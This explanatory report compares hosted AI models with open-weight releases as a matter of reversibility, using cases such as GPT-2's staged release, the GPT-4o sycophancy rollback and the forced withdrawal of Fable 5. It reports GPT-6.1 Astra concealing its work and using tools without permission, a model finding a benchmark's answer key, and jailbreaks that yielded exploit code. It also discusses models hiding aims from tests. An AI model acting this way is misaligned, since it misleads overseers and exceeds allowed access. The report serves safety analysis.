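# Reversibility of AI Deployment and the Case of Open-Weight Release

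## Model weights, release stages and the demand for understanding

The reversibility of an AI deployment is the degree to which a developer can undo it after finding something wrong. It depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet can switch it off. If the developer instead publishes the model as a file for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

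Some people conclude that a developer needs to know the most about a model before a release it can't take back, and less before one it can. This matters in practice because downloadable models are now very widely used. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were downloadable models from Chinese developers.

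### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting the influence of different parts of its input. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusted the weights to improve its predictions. No engineer chose the individual numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading through them.

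Weights are also a file. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that this makes them both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the information, and on a suitable computer the tool can write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

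With a hosted model, the user types into a website, or a program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and send back the output. The developer can filter inputs and outputs and watch for misuse. These service-level guardrails are separate from the model's weights, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. A developer can publish similar filters alongside a downloadable model, but anyone running the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

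An open-weight release publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. People often loosely call such models "open source". Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reserves that term for models that come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify the whole system. An open-weight release may leave the training data and the model's history undisclosed.

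Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights and so its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts to make it better at drafting them. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A model made by altering a published one is called a derivative.

### The range of stages

Between keeping a model in the building and giving it to everyone there are several intermediate stages.

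| Stage | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer | Anything, including never releasing it |
| Vetted testers | Chosen researchers, auditors or companies | Usually the developer | End a tester's access; change the model before wider release |
| Monitored API | Customers or the general public | The developer | Watch use, change filters, close accounts, replace or withdraw the model |
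| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers, who can also train their own versions | The developer | All of that, and refuse training data or delete a customer's version |
| Gated download | Approved applicants | The developer and each applicant | Turn down new applicants; hold existing ones to their agreement |
| Open weights | Anyone | Anyone | Publish a corrected version and hope that people switch |

Writers divide the range of release options differently. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and treats gating (choosing who gets access) as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds an explicitly interim stage in which the developer hosts the model through an API while evaluating whether to release the weights.

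For reversibility, the important distinction is between hosted fine-tuning and gated download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line where weights become publicly available. Until then, a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but it can do none of these things to copies that have been released. Gated downloads don't fit neatly on either side of this line, because the public doesn't have the weights but the developer no longer controls every copy. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because approved users can send the files to someone else, though she still counts it as a real barrier.

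The vetted-tester stage can be reversible or irreversible, depending on whether testers receive the weights or only a connection to the developer's servers. A release can also stop at this stage, at least for a time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang notes, and offered restricted access instead.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and two meanings of "staged release"

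OpenAI was among the first developers to treat the choice of release stage as a safety decision. When it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version instead.

OpenAI released progressively larger versions over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI expected the larger models to be more useful to propagandists and spammers because they wrote more coherent text, and it used what it learned from each release to decide on the next. Between releases,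 it monitored online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research groups early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

In August OpenAI wrote that a finding from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might still stop the final release. Partners at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and showed this for four ideologies. But in a survey by partners at Cornell University, respondents rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already released. OpenAI took that small difference as a reason to go ahead, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and published the full weights.

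When OpenAI released the May version, it also judged that many groups could train a comparable system themselves. This is a judgement about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights could only gain time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

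With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an API. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few others could afford to run such large models, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. The company wrote that because it could not easily predict what people would do with the models, an API felt "inherently safer" than an open-source release "where access cannot be adjusted". It began with a private beta, reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and promised to cut off uses such as harassment and spam. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) interpreted this as a sign that OpenAI now thought the model safe enough, and easy enough to monitor, for wider use.

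The meaning of "staged release" has changed. For GPT-2, it meant publishing a series of increasingly large models. OpenAI could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, whatever it learned later, so it could only decide whether to release the next model. For hosted models, the term usually means letting more people use the same model, or letting them do more with it, and the developer can also reverse a step. Below, "staged release" covers both uses and means widening access in steps, with a decision before each one.

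### Three kinds of knowledge about a model

The understanding bar for each of those decisions is how much a developer should know about the model before release, and what kind of evidence that knowledge should rest on. "Understanding" can mean several things here. Suppose a model has refused a thousand test requests for help in making a nerve agent. From this, its developer knows how it behaved in a test, but not whether it would still refuse after a determined attacker had spent a week on it. Knowing which internal computation produces the refusal, and what would switch it off, is a third kind of understanding.

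Most published evidence is about behaviour in tests, in which developers give the model a set of tasks and score its outputs. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Testers can establish a danger with one harmful answer, but they cannot rule out harmful answers to prompts that nobody thought to try.

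A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring this as the difference in some behaviour when the same task appears under test-like and ordinary conditions. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.6 located the answer key to a web-research benchmark. In another, a UK government study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found a gap of 24 percentage points between prompts in question form and other prompts. If the wording of a prompt can matter that much, a test score supports a narrower claim about safety in use than it seems to.

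Worst-case knowledge is an estimate of the most harm someone could deliberately cause with the model. Testers act as attackers by looking for prompts that get around refusals, connecting the model to other software, or fine-tuning it on harmful material. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. The estimate depends on the attacker that testers have in mind. Zhang proposes specifying beforehand the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

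Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. One argument for requiring it before developers deploy powerful models starts from a distinction that *When can we trust model evaluations?* draws between a model's capabilities and its alignment, which is roughly whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. The essay argues that behavioural tests are probably enough to evaluate capabilities, but that judging alignment probably requires examining the model's internals.

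If testers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can fine-tune it on the relevant task. Training penalises every poor answer, so the ability will tend to come out. Testers have no comparable way to uncover hidden aims. If a model had aims its developers would reject, and could detect when they were testing it, it might give the same answers as a well-behaved model. There would then be nothing in those answers for training to correct, and more behavioural tests could keep missing the problem.

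Another, more ordinary reason to want mechanistic understanding is that other industries don't normally put powerful machinery into service without knowing how it works. But researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large model works.

### The argument in premises

With these terms, the argument about reversibility goes as follows.

1. Some serious flaws in a model appear only once people use it.
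2. A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly.
3. So a flaw in a hosted model does limited damage.
4. So a developer needs to know less about a model before hosting it.
5. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and nobody can stop others from altering them.
6. So publishing weights should face the highest understanding bar of any stage.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 are claims of fact. For premise 1, defenders can cite OpenAI's admission in its 2024 comment that, despite extensive testing, it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. Shevlane adds that a model's effects may depend on things that change after release, such as which other technologies it can be combined with. For premise 2, defenders can cite, for example, OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to revert a GPT-4o update that proved excessively sycophantic.

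Premise 3 depends on how long a flaw in a hosted model does damage. This is the detection time, which runs from release until someone recognises the flaw, plus the time withdrawal takes. If both are short, the total damage should be small. Premise 4 treats advance knowledge and the power to withdraw as two ways of limiting the same damage, so a developer with more of one needs less of the other.

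Under Premise 5, a developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights. A full recall would end all use of a model, including use of copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that released weights cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, existing copies would still work. People can also alter released weights, so the model that eventually causes harm may be a derivative that the original developer never tested.

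OpenAI gave a reason similar to premise 6 when it postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, the company's head of research according to The Decoder (2025), said "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that it can't be retired from service.

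Premise 6 puts the stages in order but doesn't specify how much knowledge each should require, or what kind. People who accept all six premises could therefore disagree about what to require before weights are released. Those worried mainly about misuse by criminals could ask for thorough worst-case testing, while those worried about models having hidden aims could ask for mechanistic understanding, which would currently rule out publishing the weights of any powerful model.

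## What withdrawing a hosted model undoes

According to premise 2, a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Undoing a release has three separate parts: ending access, so that nobody can send the model new requests; removing every copy, so that nobody can run it elsewhere; and repairing any harm its outputs have already caused. Whether premise 2 is true depends on which of these "withdraw" covers.

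Suppose a hosted model writes code for a hospital's booking system, and the code has a bug that loses appointments. When the model's developer discovers the bug, it can end all access to the model the same day by switching it off. If the weights never left the developer's computers, there are no other copies to remove. But the faulty code is still running at the hospital, and it will keep losing appointments until somebody there finds and replaces it.

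Ending access to a hosted model usually amounts to a full recall, except when someone has stolen the weights or trained another model to imitate the outputs. Repairing harm is mostly outside the developer's control, because it depends on what people did with the outputs.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The model had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

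One of these changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score OpenAI used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a developer rates the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make highly rated ones more likely. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

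Before launch, some of the expert testers who try out each new OpenAI model said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests tracked it, although people at the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and these favourable results, and it decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

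OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout watching early usage and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a developer adds to every conversation) to reduce the worst effects quickly without retraining the model. On Monday 28 April it began moving users back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

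The flawed version was therefore in use for around five days. OpenAI took about three of those days to recognise the problem and spent the rest removing it. This is fairly good evidence for premise 2, though OpenAI was in an easy position because it had an earlier version of the same model ready, which people had been using the week before. A developer that finds a flaw in an entirely new kind of product has nothing equivalent to go back to, and has to choose between leaving the flaw in place and withdrawing the product.

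The rollback ended access to the update, and because OpenAI had kept the weights to itself, it had no outside copies to recover. It couldn't undo the conversations people had already had. OpenAI said that the update had validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and it acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. If someone resigned from a job that weekend because ChatGPT had encouraged them, the older version's more balanced advice on Tuesday came too late to affect that decision.

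Nobody knows how much of this happened. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and acknowledges that sycophantic conversations can cause distress. Neither account estimates how many people were harmed. If the update led one in 100,000 weekly users to make a decision they regretted, that would be 5,000 people. Detecting a problem quickly limits the harm to each user, but a popular hosted model can still reach many users in five days.

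Almost all the changes OpenAI promised afterwards concerned how it evaluates models before launch. It said it would treat deception, hallucination (making things up), personality problems and similar issues as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The main exception was a promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which could help users notice flaws sooner.

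This is a difficulty for premise 4, the claim that a developer that can withdraw a model needs to know less about it. OpenAI successfully rolled back its model but still decided that it should have known more beforehand. However, the company also wrote that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. That supports premise 1, and it means that better testing wouldn't remove the general need for rollbacks, even if it might have made this one unnecessary.

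### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards through prompting. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The timeline below combines Anthropic's account with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on an administration official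 for the morning talks and a source at Anthropic for the 1 p.m. call.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, without success |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
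| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Within five hours of the order, Anthropic cut off a model that it said it had "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This was much quicker than the GPT-4o rollback, but Anthropic was only disabling models, while OpenAI was moving every user to another version. Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

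The Commerce Department's order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, so it didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. What a developer knows about its users limits the control that hosting gives it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the episode, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

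Restoring access for named organisations was easier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. When Fable 5 came back, only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

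Hosting also let Anthropic repair the safeguard and put the model back. During the shutdown it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones, and it reported that this stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 now answers instead. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, and these continued to affect users after the shutdown ended.

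Switching off the models did not take back what people had obtained from them between 9 and 12 June. If an attacker had used Fable 5 to find a vulnerability in a bank's software, the attacker would still know about it, and only the bank or its supplier could fix the software. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raised the possibility that China could copy Mythos through its outputs. A shutdown can prevent further copying but can't undo any that has already happened. However, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result, so there may have been little harm to repair.

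Companies also use these models to find flaws in their own code, so taking them offline hurt defenders as well as attackers, as Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, pointed out. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) reports Wysopal's view and that of David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, who thought that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries.

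The financial damage is harder to estimate, but much of it seems to have been temporary. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, put its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value at about $627 billion during the ban and raised it towards $720 billion when the ban ended. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch judged that between half and three-quarters of the fall in the pessimistic estimate had reversed, and that the rest would last because the government had set a precedent. Anthropic's prospectus told potential shareholders that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Because restoring a model doesn't fully undo the harm of withdrawing it, developers have a reason to hesitate before withdrawing one.

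### Why a developer might leave a flawed model running

Anthropic could have switched off Fable 5 at any time on 12 June, but it did so only when it received a legal order. Premise 2 is about a developer's ability to withdraw a model, but the damage a flaw does also depends on whether the developer is willing to use that ability, and how soon.

The two sides disagree about why Anthropic resisted. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026; Tom's Hardware). Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and complained that the order lacked specific details of the security concern. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model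 it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and smaller models, could produce the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, its refusal was reasonable and the shutdown added very little safety. But if the government was right, a dangerous flaw stayed open for most of a day because Anthropic, which could have closed it, didn't think it was serious.

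In either case, the decision depended on how well people understood the flaw. A developer needs some understanding of a model to decide when to withdraw it, so the power to withdraw can't fully replace that understanding. A developer that relies on that power alone will sometimes leave a dangerous model running and sometimes switch off a harmless one.

There is also no agreed threshold for action. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that is devastating power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity,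 but it didn't promise to withdraw the model. The developer of a hosted model can often do something milder first, such as changing a filter or a system prompt. This is usually an advantage, but it also lets the developer put off a shutdown it ought to carry out.

Developers also have financial and competitive reasons to keep a model available. A developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model, while much of the harm from leaving it up falls on other people. Its customers may move to a rival whose model has the same weakness, in which case the withdrawal costs the developer money and protects hardly anyone. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. That is a fair objection to a very low threshold for recalls, since Anthropic doubts that anyone can currently make a model immune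 to jailbreaks. Linthicum expected the June order to affect rivals as well, and suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

Users can resist a withdrawal too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, some describing GPT-4o as a friend or a source of emotional support, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying users. OpenAI was retiring an old product rather than responding to an emergency. People had been using GPT-4o for more than a year, whereas the version OpenAI withdrew in April was a few days old.

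Withdrawing a model probably gets harder the longer it has been in service, because people come to depend on it. After the April rollback, OpenAI observed that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of a year earlier. A company that has built its customer service around one model has to rewrite prompts and test a replacement before it can switch, and a sudden withdrawal may stop its work altogether.

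Some flaws may make users attached to a model, and so make the flaws harder to remove. OpenAI launched its sycophantic update because the people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. If the flattery had been a little subtler, the company might have taken months to recognise it, and by then the users it affected most could have been the ones who objected most to losing it.

A developer avoids most of these pressures if it stops a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, ahead of a planned launch in October. Because no customer ever had the model, the case isn't evidence that developers withdraw released models quickly. It does show OpenAI accepting a commercial cost over a problem with a model's behaviour,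 as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. Withdrawing a released model would have cost more, because nobody yet depended on GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month.

OpenAI's researchers found during internal testing that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model concealed what it had and hadn't done during tasks, and that it used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. Cancelling the launch wouldn't reverse anything the model had already done to a real outside service, so even a model that stays inside the company can cause harm that needs repairing.

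How long a flaw takes to detect depends heavily on what kind it is. Anyone who read a few of GPT-4o's replies that weekend could see the flattery, and hundreds of millions of people could read them. Fable 5's weakness was less visible, but Amazon's researchers were looking for jailbreaks and found one within days. A model that misreports its own work is harder to catch, because its user sees a satisfactory report and has no particular reason to doubt it. If OpenAI had missed this flaw in testing and released GPT-6.1 Astra, it could still have switched the model off within hours of learning about the problem. But it might not have learned of it until somebody compared the model's reports with what it had done.

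## Why the power to withdraw may lower the bar

Under premise 4, a developer that can withdraw a model needs to know less about it before deploying it. Economists have studied a general version of this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about forests and roads.

### The value of keeping an option open

The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) retells their example, in which the authorities must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and don't yet know what each choice is worth.

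If the authorities log a forest and then learn that it was worth more standing, they can't reverse the decision, whereas if they preserve it, they can still log it should that prove more valuable. Preserving the forest therefore has some value beyond the recreation it provides in the meantime, and Arrow and Fisher argued that the authorities should subtract the value of the lost option from the expected benefits of logging. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

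Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose a planner replaces every uncertain quantity with its expected value and picks the best option. Henry showed that this planner will choose the irreversible option too often, even if indifferent to risk, because the calculation leaves out the chance to learn and change course. Under this "irreversibility effect", someone who expects more information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for the effect in the choices of experimental subjects.

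The effect occurs only with uncertainty, an irreversible option and some prospect of learning more. If nobody will ever know more about the forest than they do now, waiting has no informational value.

Publishing a model's weights corresponds to felling the trees. A developer can host a model now and publish it next month, but can't return to hosting alone after publishing. Unlike leaving a forest alone, hosting gives people much of the model's benefit while the developer waits. The theory therefore gives good reason to treat publication more strictly than hosting, but it doesn't settle how much a developer must know to host a model safely.

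### Exceptions to the irreversibility effect

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) found that the prospect of better information makes people keep more flexibility for some kinds of choices but not others.

In Epstein's simplest case, the choice is all or nothing. Committing now leaves no later decision for new information to improve, so its expected value stays the same however good that information is, while the expected value of waiting rises as the information gets better. Better information can therefore only shift the decision towards waiting.

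Epstein then imagined a planner who can pave over any part of a piece of farmland. Again, the planner paves less today when better information is coming, but only if that information could change what the planner does next. If the planner would leave the remaining farmland alone after either of two possible reports, merging them into one vaguer report makes no difference. Likewise, a trial of an AI model has no option value if the developer would publish the weights whatever the trial showed.

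The effect becomes ambiguous in Epstein's model of saving. A person divides their wealth between three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. Because spending is irreversible, better information is a reason to save now, but it also improves the person's prospects, which is a reason to spend. Better information raises saving if the person's relative risk aversion is below 1 and lowers it if it is above 1. The effect is similarly ambiguous for a firm that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product.

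Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar restriction for a product that may cause damage later. In their model, expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence is roughly how much extra people save when the future becomes riskier.

These exceptions probably don't weaken the case for caution about weights much. A developer can publish a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it either publishes a given model's weights or doesn't, which is Epstein's all-or-nothing case. The exceptions matter more for a hosted model, where the developer also chooses how many people to give access to. If it expects to learn a lot soon, it might reasonably let in more people now or fewer.

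### Learning that requires use

A bigger difficulty for AI is that waiting may not produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Under Premise 1, however, some flaws in a model appear only once people use it, so a developer that waits may never find them.

Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear. Its example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

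*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. In its model, a planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, without knowing whether it is harmful. In one version, the chance of discovering a harm rises with adoption. In the other, which Gans calls "lab learning", researchers can discover it without any adoption. The table shows how the prospect of learning affects first-period adoption. An "optimist" is a planner who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a "pessimist" is one who wouldn't.

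| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning requires use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| Learning happens in the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; no change for pessimists |

The top right-hand cell supports publishing weights early only for flaws that hosted use wouldn't reveal. In that cell, only real use reveals the flaws, so even a worried planner may have to accept some irreversible use in order to learn. But Gans's pessimist adopts only partially, which a developer can do by hosting the model for a tenth of its customers but not by publishing the weights. Hosting moves the decision to the top left-hand cell, where people use the model and the developer can still change course.

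Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about a technology's dangers at the same rate however much it uses the technology. When a disaster occurs in their model, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. The best path is then to adopt slowly at first and speed up after a long period without disaster. Adoption should usually be slower if the technology is improving faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

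A developer's ability to withdraw a hosted model doesn't mean society can go back to how things were. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools have adopted language models like ChatGPT, it may be impossible to roll back their use, even if the models clearly harm learning. OpenAI could switch off a particular model, but pupils would go to another one, and teachers would already have rearranged their courses.

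Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back, while a regulator sets a ceiling that changes as evidence comes in. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that this moving ceiling gives the regulator the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn. They also observe that going slowly gives society time to build defences, which helps even if nobody learns anything about the technology.

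### A model of the release decision

None of these papers distinguishes between a hosted model and published weights, but a simple expected-value model can. Suppose a developer must choose between releasing an AI model and never releasing it. The AI model brings a benefit *b* each month. With probability *p* it has a serious flaw and also does harm *h* each month. People would use it for *T* months, but if it is flawed, the developer withdraws it after *d* months, including the time to detect the flaw and complete the withdrawal. The flaw may also do immediate harm *k* that no withdrawal can prevent.

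If the AI model is sound, releasing it gains *bT*. If it is flawed, releasing it loses (*h* − *b*)*d* + *k*. Release is worth it on average when the chance of soundness times the gain exceeds the chance of a flaw times the loss, which means that *p* must be below this break-even probability:

p* = bT / (bT + (h − b)d + k)

For open weights the developer can't withdraw anything, so *d* equals *T*. If *k* is also zero, the formula reduces to *b*/*h*.

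Suppose the model provides 1 unit of benefit a month, a flaw in it does 50 units of harm a month, and people would use it for 36 months. These numbers are invented, and the comparison between rows matters more than any single figure.

| Time until withdrawal | Break-even chance of a flaw, no immediate harm | Break-even chance, immediate harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 82% | 0.36% |
| Half a month | 60% | 0.36% |
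| 3 months | 20% | 0.35% |
| 12 months | 5.8% | 0.34% |
| 36 months (open weights) | 2.0% | 0.31% |

In the middle column, premise 4 looks very strong. A developer that can withdraw within half a month could host a model that is more likely than not to be flawed and still do more good than harm on average. To publish the same model's weights, it would need to be 98% confident that the model had no such flaw. In the right-hand column, hosting has almost no advantage, because nearly all the harm happens before the developer can withdraw the model.

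(The model is close to the reversible case in Gans. With two periods, withdrawal after one, and no immediate harm, the formula gives the threshold that follows from Gans's proof, provided the second period counts as much as the first. The published statement of that threshold has a minus sign where the proof requires a plus.)

A break-even chance of 60% comes from comparing release only with never releasing the model. A developer can usually run more tests first, so being below break-even doesn't by itself justify releasing a model that is 59% likely to be flawed. The value of those tests is a better measure of the understanding bar.

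Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1%, there is no immediate harm, and a perfect test would tell the developer before release whether the flaw was there. The test would prevent an expected loss of about 0.25 units for a hosted model (1% of 24.5) and about 17.6 units for open weights (1% of 1,764). It is worth 72 times as much for open weights because a flaw would do damage for 72 times as long.

If the immediate harm is 10,000 and the chance of a flaw is 0.1%, the same perfect test is worth about 10.0 units for a hosted model and 11.8 for open weights, so the developer has almost as much reason to investigate before hosting the model as before releasing its weights.

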